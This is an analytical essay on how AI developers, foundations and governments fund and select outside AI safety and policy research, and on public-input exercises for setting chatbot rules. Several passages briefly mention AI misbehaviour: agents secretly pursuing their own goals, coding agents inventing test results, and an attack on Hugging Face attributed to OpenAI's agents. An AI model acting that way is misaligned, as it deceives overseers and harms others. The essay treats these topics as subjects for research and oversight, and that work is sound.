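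It is much harder to say what the $10 million achieved. Most of the work should be public, but no one can tell from papers alone which projects would have found another funder. Because so many applied, OpenAI had plenty of narrowly rejected applicants to compare with its grantees.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, about two months after it was due to choose the grantees. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* relays a New Yorker investigation which found that the company had also dissolved its AGI-readiness team and dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. The grants did not disappear with the team, as Oxford announced its award that November. But the promised conversations with OpenAI's researchers were more fragile than the money, because the company's specialists in the grantees' subject no longer worked as a team.

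The episode weakens the argument that developers should choose the problems because they know most about them. That knowledge belongs to particular employees, who can leave or lose influence while a grant still has a year to run. OpenAI had also hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. A doctoral student who moved into alignment because of the programme needed several years of support, so it was risky to rely on one year's funding from a company that might change its priorities.

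### What the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme has disclosed

The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme is much larger. Its staff chose the four areas themselves, and Zaremba says they looked for large, near-term risks where the money could have an immediate impact. He also describes in some detail what the foundation wants in each area. In biosecurity, it will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, it expects to help important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

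His plans for model safety include independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and further alignment research. For young people, he wants independent studies of how AI affects learning, development and human connection. These choices are sensible, and several fit the argument about neglected work. For example, hospitals and water companies have little reason to pay for security tools that all their peers could then use.

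In mid-2026 Zaremba promised that the OpenAI Foundation would soon publish its first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million. On 1 October, the foundation's home page still linked to his essay for the latest news. He doesn't name the recipients or grant terms in the essay, so readers can't tell from it whether the foundation is buying specified projects or giving flexible support within four broad areas.

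The foundation has been more open about health. When Mahajan and Trefethen announced its $125 million for scientific data, they named some recipients and described their work. One, OpenADMET, will build open datasets and run blinded competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs small molecules. The foundation may have good reasons to say less about its resilience grants, since a published list of cybersecurity grants could point attackers to weak targets, but that would not explain its silence about grants for studying teenagers. A funder that specifies its projects so that it can account for the money should publish the specifications unless doing so would be dangerous.

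### Small grants for policy and mental health

OpenAI's 14 policy projects are easier to inspect. The company offered $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in API credits. More than 400 people and organisations responded to the call, so at most 3.5% succeeded. The projects last six months, and OpenAI says the results will appear in 2027.

Each project has a stated output. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, will work on the problem of AI systems that improve themselves without adequate control. It plans to define warning signs, classify incidents so that laboratories can discuss them in the same terms, and propose when companies and governments should act together. Anyone will be able to check in 2027 whether the classification exists. It matters far more whether a laboratory uses it, which will take longer to learn.

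The credits will suit some recipients better than others. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is building AI agents to simulate how households respond to government payments, which can use a lot of computing. The Tax Foundation is writing a white paper on how AI could change the sources of public revenue. That project probably needs an economist's time more than credits.

It is not entirely clear how OpenAI chose the winners. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that the company judged proposals on the feasibility, cost and responsible implementation of their policies. OpenAI's announcement presents similar points as questions that the funded researchers will examine. If the newspaper misread the announcement, the selection criteria remain unknown, and rejected applicants can't tell whether their method was weak or their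 idea was unwelcome.

OpenAI has also funded outside research on AI and mental health, apparently through a grant call that Granted now lists as closed. Granted says the grants support foundational safety work as people use AI in personal areas of their lives, and that OpenAI is exploring ways to expand the work because of high interest.

Mental health is a good subject for a call for proposals that names the problem and leaves the method open. A developer may notice that many users talk to its chatbot about self-harm, but a clinician is better able to judge which replies would help them. The clinician still needs access to suitably anonymised conversations. Without them, she would have to rely on volunteers or invented patients, and might miss the pattern that led the company to fund the research.

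### Fellowships as a middle form

A fellowship is a compromise between specifying a project and letting the recipient choose one. The funder selects people for their ability, gives them a broad set of topics and provides mentors who help them settle on a question. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI favours research ability, technical judgement and the capacity to get things done over academic credentials. Applicants can come from fields such as social science and cybersecurity, but they need letters of reference.

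Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or use an office in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Fellows have less than five months to choose a question, run experiments and finish the paper, benchmark or dataset that OpenAI expects, which gives them good reason to pick something that will probably work.

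Fellows also get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can send a public model thousands of prompts and study its answers, which is enough for much useful research. They can't see how the model changed during training or what the company's monitoring systems flagged. The evaluators who began work at OpenAI in November have far better access. According to ITPro, it includes model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training data and talks with the engineers responsible.

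If developers should design projects because they can see inside their models, a programme that gives researchers no access to internal systems loses much of the benefit. Mentors can pass on some of what they know, but fellows cannot check it. OpenAI is understandably worried about letting dozens of short-term visitors into its systems, but it could address this by giving a few fellows supervised access for projects that need it.

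Anthropic's similar programme covers alignment, interpretability and AI security, and Campus Technology reports that the fellows typically produce publicly available research. Both programmes train people as well as fund papers. A fellow whose experiment fails may still become a good safety researcher, so judging a fellowship only by its papers would undervalue it.

Mentoring can also limit a researcher's independence. Mentors tend to suggest problems they find interesting and methods they already use, and a young researcher who wants a job at the company has a strong incentive to agree. A fellow might have less freedom in practice than a grantee who answered a narrower call for proposals and then worked alone.

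### Coefficient Giving's more flexible call

The 2025 call from Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, shows how a funder can name the problems without insisting on one kind of grant. The funder expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, four times the Fast Grants budget. Applicants could request between $50,000 and $5 million. The smallest grants might cover API credits or other research expenses, and the funder expected to decide some of these requests faster than usual. A team could seek salaries for a single project lasting six months to two years, and a new professor could request money to set up a laboratory.

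The call also offered general support to existing research nonprofits and seed money for new ones, though new organisations had to meet a higher standard. So a funder can use a list of problems to find promising people and then give them money with few restrictions. The six-person laboratory could have applied under the heading of control evaluations, which test whether people can keep an untrustworthy AI system in check, and received money it could also spend on an accountant.

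Naming topics and restricting spending are separate decisions, though funders often make them together. The arguments about neglected problems and newcomers support naming topics, but not stopping a laboratory from changing course in the third month. Only the arguments about stopping failed work and accounting for money support tighter terms, and they apply most strongly to large grants for untested recipients.

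Coefficient Giving is a useful comparison because it has no frontier model to protect, but its finances are not entirely separate from the industry's. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that its next wave of money depends on two companies' stock market listings. She also reports that it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A nonprofit with such backing can examine a developer without needing a grant from that developer.

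### Whether calls steer the field

Critics of such calls worry that researchers will study whatever funders ask for. AI safety is a small field, so a few large programmes can influence what new researchers learn. A student who sees $10 million on offer for interpretability will probably take a course in it. In a few years she will be reviewing other people's proposals, and she will understand the ones about interpretability best.

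Open Philanthropy warned that its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew, and did not claim that they were objectively the most important. It marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It had a practical reason to favour familiar areas, because evaluators can't easily judge proposals they don't understand. But a field that may be on the wrong track particularly needs new approaches, and those were among the hardest to get funded.

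Several funders with different lists would reduce the danger, as would bodies like the AI Safety Fund, which chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. But the lists overlap a good deal. OpenAI in 2023 and Open Philanthropy in 2025 both asked for work on interpretability, on scalable oversight and on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. An outsider can't easily tell whether they agreed because these are the most promising topics or because their staff read the same papers and talk to the same people.

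Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes that the American recipients of the policy grants come from across the political spectrum, so the company does not seem to have favoured one party's allies. But a politically varied group can still work within the funder's assumptions. Two projects, one in Brussels and one in Brazil, will study a "Right to AI", and another will compare how American states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres. None of the 14 projects is designed to study whether governments should slow AI development, although the work on self-improving systems could lead to that question. Perhaps nobody proposed such a study. OpenAI could show whether anyone did by publishing a summary of the ideas it turned down.

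Calls aimed at communities can narrow the choice even more. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership that invites cities to propose ways of using frontier AI to improve public services. A city whose clinics mainly need more nurses would have to recast its problem as one AI could solve, or go without the funding.

Funders can limit this steering and still issue calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas, though it gave priority to proposals within them. A funder could make a firmer promise by reserving a fixed share of its money, perhaps a fifth, for problems that applicants choose, and assigning different reviewers to those proposals. If the work funded from that share turned out better than the rest, the funder would learn that its list was too narrow.

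## The case for letting an independent body choose

A developer worried about narrowing the field can go further than setting aside a fifth of its money and let an intermediary choose all the problems and recipients. The developer supplies the funding, and perhaps computing time or access to its models.

### What a developer gains by giving up control

The main reason to let an independent body choose who does the research is credibility. Suppose a laboratory reports that one company's coding agents almost never invent test results. If that company picked the laboratory and paid for the study, readers will suspect sponsorship bias. The same finding is more credible, and so more useful to both the public and the company, if a panel with no stake in the company picked the laboratory. A developer that expects good results therefore has a selfish reason to give up control of the choice.

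Competing developers can also pay into the same fund. Every developer needs a good test of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and each would rather have a competitor pay for it. A shared fund splits the cost and weakens each donor's influence over grantees, because a researcher who angers one of four equal donors puts a quarter of the fund's income at risk rather than all of it. But pooling doesn't protect researchers when the donors all want the same thing. A study that recommended delaying every frontier release would annoy all four, which is a good reason to include governments and charities as donors.

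An outside body may also pick work that a developer's staff would overlook. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies like it have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that conceptual and theoretical ideas may not fit any one organisation's plans. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls believing that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a developer, which he now calls "a bad take". He partly blames groupthink for the fairly narrow set of strategies that companies' safety teams pursue.

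### What independence requires

A donor can appoint an outside manager and still keep the decisions that matter. To be independent in practice, an intermediary needs control of:

- the criteria, because a donor that writes them can exclude unwelcome research before anyone applies
- the selection, with no vote or veto for the donor
- the contracts, so that grantees answer to the intermediary and have its guarantee that they may publish
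- renewals, so that a grantee gains nothing by pleasing the donor

The intermediary also needs money that donors can't quickly withdraw. If a fund receives $2.5 million a year from each of four developers and one leaves after an embarrassing report, the fund loses a quarter of its budget within a year. Its staff will have that loss in mind when they next consider a proposal that could embarrass a donor. If all four developers had deposited three years' money at the start, the same departure wouldn't reduce the fund's budget until the fourth year.

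Donors who paid in advance would be stuck with the fund if it turned out to be incompetent. They could keep the right to recover unspent money if an outside auditor found fraud or gross mismanagement, but not because they disliked a result.

### How the Alignment Project picked its grantees

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, British and Canadian public bodies, and several philanthropic funders. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money.

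The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was about 7.5%, close to that of the People-First AI Fund's first open call. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, within the normal range of £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees could also get cloud computing, API credits and advice from the Institute's researchers.

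*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which the Institute issued for this first round, set out a two-stage application process. Applicants began with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor" from the Institute. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The Institute kept sponsors off this panel so they wouldn't argue for projects they had helped to write.

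This is a careful process, but most of the choosing happened early. The research sponsors did the first quality review and rejected about seven of every eight applications. The timetable allowed about a week to read the applications, which would have totalled nearly a million words if every applicant had used the full word limit. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback. The taste of the Institute's staff therefore probably influenced the final list more than the panel did.

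The UK AI Security Institute gave outsiders a larger role in its earlier grants for systemic safety, which covers the risks AI poses to wider society. It says more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed those. The Institute then picked the final 20. This method does more to limit the influence of a small team's preferences, but it takes far more people's time.

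The Alignment Project's choices look different from those a developer would typically make. The Institute highlighted a project by economists at Yale and MIT, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems, and work at Stanford on a training method with more predictable results. An economist who read the call for OpenAI's Fast Grants might have assumed it wasn't meant for economists.

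Another highlighted project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI systems that are safe by design. Bengio is one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, who, according to the UK AI Security Institute, "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. That role doesn't mean he judged LawZero's proposal, and the Institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. In such a small field, a fund that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant would have few experts left. But the Institute could reassure rejected applicants by publishing who recused themselves from which decisions.

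### Whether OpenAI stayed out of the selection

OpenAI says its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, but let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so the criteria and shortlist already existed. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. If the Institute worked down a single ranked list, the money let it fund projects further down the list without changing their order.

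However, the Project's rules gave funders more power than OpenAI says it used. The guidance let each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) repeats that some funders may add their own scoring, and describes the grant agreement as one between the recipient's institution and "the funder(s)". At least one funder has its own channel for grants. The Canadian research institute Amii (2026) reports that two of its projects received their money through a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian member of the coalition. So the Alignment Project is partly a common fund and partly a shared application system from which funders can choose projects.

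OpenAI may well have declined to use these powers. Outsiders can't confirm this, because neither OpenAI nor the Institute said in their announcements which grantees OpenAI's money supports. The assurance also covers only one round. A developer considering a second gift will look at what the first one paid for, and a fund that wants the second gift knows this. The Institute could settle the matter by removing developers' right to score applications in future rounds.

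A fund that is independent of its donors can still supervise its grantees closely. The Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a grantee reports on its milestones, and typically expects monthly calls with the research sponsor. OpenAI's Fast Grants asked for a brief email every quarter. A researcher could therefore have more freedom with a grant directly from OpenAI than with OpenAI money distributed by a government body.

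The rules on publication were also surprisingly weak. The Institute told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money, and advised them to clarify requirements with the funder before releasing results. It did this because some recipients were companies that would receive venture capital and might have commercial secrets. But the teams that OpenAI funds directly to study children keep control of their conclusions. An intermediary that handles developers' money should offer every academic and nonprofit grantee at least that much control.

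### How the AI Safety Fund lost its outside manager

The AI Safety Fund's four corporate donors, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, initially administered the fund to keep some distance between it and the companies.

The fund announced its first round in April 2024. Meridian explained in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the money would go to researchers the fund had approached, not to winners of an open competition. The researchers would develop ways of evaluating frontier models, including benchmarks and red-teaming. Approaching people directly is quick, and it makes sense when only a few teams can do the work, but it shuts out researchers the fund doesn't know.

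Open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content followed in late 2024. The fund's manager, Meridian Institute (2025), announced on 12 May that it would wind down, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a financial crisis, a shrinking pipeline of work and the difficult funding climate for American nonprofits. The Forum itself took over the fund.

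This kept the money available for research, but the donors' association now runs the fund, so the separation that Meridian had provided is gone. That matters even if nobody has acted badly. A researcher who wants a second grant must now satisfy a body that the developers founded, which an outside administrator is supposed to prevent. The donors could have avoided the problem by naming a replacement administrator in the original agreement.

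In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000. It doesn't say whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choices. The topics suggest that the fund was willing to support work that could embarrass its donors:

- Apollo Research is building monitors that detect agents secretly pursuing goals of their own, using only behaviour visible from outside the model.
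- SecureBio is evaluating whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

The Forum named the winners about a year after the calls. By then, a team that had designed its study around the best models of late 2024 would have had newer ones to test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

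The AI Safety Fund has also produced a tool that developers can use, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the test as 322 questions that combine text with images such as original photographs and micrographs. They test whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong, which matters because a would-be attacker might get stuck at that point. Experts checked the questions, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the dataset.

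A pooled fund is a good way to pay for such a test, though SecureBio might have found the money elsewhere. All the developers can run the test on their models, and regulators can compare the scores more confidently than if one of the companies had written the questions.

Answering questions about laboratory work is also different from helping a beginner do it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, therefore funded a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure, one group with help from an AI model and the other with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the findings and determines whether and when they are published. This gives control over sensitive results to people with a plausible reason to withhold them, rather than to companies whose products the results might make look dangerous.

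SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both won another grant in the second round. Nemesys Insights had written about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models give dangerous help with bacteria. Rewarding teams that deliver is sensible, but these repeat grants also show why it matters that the developers' association now controls renewals.

### The turn to narrow projects

The Forum plans to spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks. This is reasonable, because the fund has perhaps a few million dollars left, which wouldn't go far across the whole field. But the Forum now decides which bottlenecks are urgent, so the fund looks increasingly like a joint programme of project grants by four developers. They still share the cost, but they can claim less credibility for the fund than when Meridian was in charge.

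| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over £27 million | Over $10 million |
| Manager | UK AI Security Institute | Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Donors | Developers, governments, philanthropies and investors | Four developers and philanthropies |
| Latest selection | 60 projects from over 800 applications | 11 projects from over 100 proposals |
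| Plans | No similar programme likely in 2026 | Narrowly scoped projects |

### A government has its own agenda

The Alignment Project has a stronger claim to independence from developers, but the British government, which launched it, isn't neutral about AI. At the launch, the government said that solving alignment would maintain Britain's competitive edge and remove a large barrier to the adoption of AI, which is a lack of trust. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the point about trust in February 2026. But good alignment research could make people trust AI less, for instance by showing that a popular safety method fails in powerful models. A minister who has promised growth from AI may not want to fund much research with findings like that.

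The Institute has scientific preferences too. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Project, praises its efforts to develop methods with provable guarantees, and many of the funded projects draw on mathematics and learning theory. This focus usefully balances the mostly experimental work done inside companies, but it doesn't help a researcher whose ideas suit neither the companies nor the Institute.

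The Institute also needs developers' cooperation. It recruits staff partly by advertising its priority access to leading models, and a company that felt badly treated might reduce that access. Private philanthropy has ties to developers too. Coefficient Giving is waiting for stock market listings that, according to Stan, could bring it $40 billion a year.

### Intermediaries can fail without any pressure from donors

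In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and it later repeated the date in *Our priority research areas*. The round did not open, and by August the Institute said on the home page of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. Any researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal had to look for another funder.

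Several people who had run the Project were leaving around this time. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, all from the Institute, helped found Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. Holness-Tofts had led the Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Irving gave family reasons for leaving the Institute. The departures are a plausible cause of the Project's change of plan, but its home page doesn't explain the change.

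The conditions for independence would not have prevented this or Meridian's collapse, because they protect an intermediary from its donors, not from insolvency or the loss of key staff. A developer that lets an intermediary choose its grants should therefore ask to see the intermediary's accounts, and pay a fair share of its running costs as well as the grants. It could also divide its money between two or more bodies so that one closure would not stop the whole programme, though this would mean more paperwork for everyone.

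### Distance can cost access and relevance

An intermediary can give a researcher money, computing time and advice, but it cannot decide how much access another organisation gives to its models. In 2024, the AI Safety Fund limited its grants to research on deployed versions of models. The Alignment Project offers API credits, which have the same limits as those in OpenAI's fellowship.

The need for access to a developer's models depends on the research. An economist who models the incentives of AI systems doesn't need an unreleased model. Irving thinks work goes most smoothly inside a company when it requires reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. The Alignment Project leans towards theory, which suits its distance from developers. The AI Safety Fund concentrates on evaluating dangerous capabilities, and problems there are most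 useful to find before release, so its limit to deployed models was a much greater drawback.

The gap may widen if, as Resolution's founders expect, developers keep some of their best models from the public for long periods and refuse them to outside groups that lack strong security. The founders want to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and one reason for building a large organisation is to spread the cost of security over many projects. A six-person laboratory with an average grant from the Alignment Project could hardly spread the cost this way. The founders still decided against joining a developer, partly because they may need to warn the public that alignment is not working and believe they could do so more loudly from outside.

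Independent funds also risk paying for research that no developer uses. The Alignment Project tries to prevent this by asking applicants how others will apply their findings and how the work fits the needs of industry or regulators. These questions suit a tool like the Virology Capabilities Test. Reviewers should apply them less strictly to theory, because a company that still expects today's methods to work will see no use for an idea that would matter only if they failed.

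Access is harder to delegate than money. Once a developer has paid a fund, the fund can choose a study the developer dislikes. But if the study needs an unreleased model, the developer can still stop it by refusing access. To give up that veto, the developer would have to agree in advance to provide a stated level of access to any project the fund selected, as long as the team passed a security check by a third party. It would also have to publish its reasons whenever it refused.

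## The case for giving affected communities the decision

Intermediaries usually fill their selection panels with experts. A tenant who lost her home after following a chatbot's advice is unlikely to sit on one, though she knows something about AI's failures that the experts may not. Some people argue that those like her should help decide what a developer funds, and even how its models behave. Developers have experimented with involving the public since 2022, but they have mostly asked for opinions and kept the decisions.

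### Four degrees of involvement

Suppose a city plans to let a chatbot answer tenants' questions about eviction. It could involve tenants to four different degrees:

- It could inform them, by publishing what the chatbot does and how often it makes mistakes.
- It could consult them, by asking for their views and then deciding for itself.
- It could design the service jointly with them, so that neither side can settle the rules without the other.
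- It could give them control of the budget or the outcome, including the power to cancel the chatbot.

The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if the tenants say no. If they have only been informed or consulted, the city can go ahead with the project anyway. Under joint design, it has to keep negotiating, and if the tenants have control, the project stops.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) describes an older and more detailed scale, Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Arnstein devised it for public planning. It has eight rungs, from "manipulation" at the bottom to "citizen control" at the top, and she thought the lower rungs were tokenistic. *Going public* lists citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and reach a verdict, among the methods that give people real power. I think that depends on the jury's terms, because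 if a developer can ignore the verdict, the jury is only a careful form of consultation.

### Why bearing a harm might give people a say

One argument for going beyond consultation is that the people an AI system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) says this is partly because what counts as toxic or biased language depends on context. For example, a tenant can tell a developer that a chatbot's answer was legally correct but frightened her into moving out.

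But some harms are invisible to the people who bear them. If screening software rejects a tenant's application, she may never learn that software was involved, let alone that it rejects people like her more often. Detecting that pattern takes data from thousands of applications. People who recognise a harm may also be wrong about its cause or the best remedy. So the argument about knowledge is a stronger case for joint design, in which tenants and researchers pool what they know, than for giving tenants sole control.

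The other argument is about rights. If a company's product can cause someone to lose her home, she arguably has a claim to help decide how it works, even if an expert would choose better. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* takes the more cautious position that people affected by a policy should have the right to communicate about its contents and to understand the reasons for it. A developer could respect those rights by consulting people and explaining its decisions. Giving them control of the decision requires a stronger premise, such as the view that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent.

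That premise applies most naturally to releasing a model, because the release creates the risk. It's less obvious that harmed people have a right to direct a developer's grants, since a grant doesn't usually impose anything on them. Their claim is strongest when the developer presents the grants as its remedy for harm it has caused.

### What three developers asked the public in 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Zaremba, who now runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, co-wrote the call, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, so about 1% succeeded.

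The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an open-source platform. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. A grader model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and training pushes the chatbot towards the chosen answers.

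Meta ran Community Forums, in which people discussed a topic online in small groups, questioned experts, and completed surveys before and after. In October 2023, it held one with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on what principles should guide how chatbots interact with users.

| | OpenAI's Democratic Inputs | Collective Constitutional AI | Meta's 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | OpenAI offered a list; teams could add their own | Anthropic and its partner asked for chatbot rules; participants wrote them | Meta chose the topic; organisers prepared 38 proposals |
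| Who took part | People recruited by ten teams, which each had to involve at least 500 | 1,002 American adults familiar with generative AI | 1,545 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| What participants received | Left to the teams | No fee announced | Help with technology, internet access and childcare; no fee announced |
| What changed | New tools and a new team at OpenAI | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | A more neutral default for AI agents, according to Meta |

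The developers disclosed much less about what participants were paid than about how many took part. OpenAI's budget allowed at most $200 per participant if a team recruited the minimum of 500, and that money also had to cover the team's salaries and software. One of OpenAI's ten teams, Ubuntu-AI, made payment central to its project by building a platform that pays African creative workers for information about their designs.

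### Who set the agenda, and who turned up

OpenAI's list included questions such as whether AI assistants should give medical advice and how far they should adapt to a user's tastes. These are good questions for the public because they depend on values as well as expertise. But the grants covered only how models behave, although OpenAI acknowledged that a democratic process could also address AI's economic impact and how its benefits are distributed. None of the three exercises covered whether a company should release a model at all.

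Anthropic's participants had the most freedom because they could propose their own rules, but the organisers still had to decide which ones to keep. The Collective Intelligence Project cut 1,127 statements to 275, removing duplicates and nonsense but also ideas that a constitution couldn't implement. One statement it removed would have restricted people with criminal records from using AI.

The organisers also limited the final exercise to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people who knew little about AI had often submitted confused or off-topic statements in pilot tests. This made the results more usable, but it excluded people who are affected by AI and have taken no interest in it.

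Meta's sample had a similar problem for a different reason. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that a polling firm interviewed about 16,000 people, of whom 9.4% took part in the forum. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and consider them generalisable to each country's population, but this weighting can't correct for an interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a survey that Huang and colleagues cite found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier. Some of OpenAI's teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

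The people a company's technology affects are also not always its users. Meta describes the forums as a way to learn from people who use its platforms, and it picked countries where it has many users. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never have used a Meta product.

### How a consensus rule can hide a minority

Anthropic and its partner wanted to stop a majority from outvoting everyone else. They used software to sort participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups. They then gave each statement a score, called group-aware consensus, by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

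score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The constitution included statements that scored about 0.723 or more. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and fall just short. If one group had 900 members, 99% of whom agreed, and the other had 102, half of whom agreed, the statement would have the support of about 94% of all participants but would score only 0.495 and be excluded. So the rule can protect a fairly small group if its members vote alike.

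Measuring agreement within each group doesn't protect people who face the same harm but don't vote as a group. Suppose 20 of the 1,002 participants were blind and were spread evenly between the two groups. If all 20 opposed a rule because it would make the chatbot unusable for them, they would lower each group's agreement by only about two percentage points. The participants did adopt a principle favouring answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, but this good outcome depended on other people's goodwill.

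The threshold came from Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. This was technically sensible, because they knew that training worked with a list of about that length. But the rule also favoured uncontroversial ideas. Among the statements it excluded were one that AI should put the common good above individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A developer still has to deal with that conflict, and in this experiment the researchers left the trade-offs between principles to the model.

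### What the companies did with the answers

Anthropic's exercise had the most measurable effect. The researchers trained two small models that were identical except for their constitutions. The model trained on the public's rules did about as well as the other in tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post on the same experiment, describes the difference in bias as clear but small. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that the exercise led it to add a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities. The exercise therefore changed a product, though Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

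OpenAI never intended its grants to bind the company. It said that the specific answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them. Several teams found that public opinion on AI often changed, sometimes from day to day, so a single survey may not be enough to settle a question. One team produced policy guidelines that each won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. OpenAI reported no changes to its models from these results, but it announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models.

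Meta says its community forums have directly affected its products. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum helped its designers decide to give AI agents a more neutral default. Meta also credits an earlier forum, on bullying in its virtual worlds, with directly contributing to the addition of a tool called mute assist. These claims may well be true, but only Meta knows what it would have done without the forums. The 2023 participants also overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know about it. A company that makes personalised products probably wanted that answer. A better sign of influence would be a case where the company did something the public asked for against its own interests.

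The forum also changed its participants. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the share who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Participants became more aware of some problems too. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. An outside committee vetted the briefing materials, and these mixed results suggest that the forum informed participants more than it promoted AI to them.

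### The exercises since 2024

OpenAI changed its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, as a result of a study described in *Collective alignment* (2025). The study included about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

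OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

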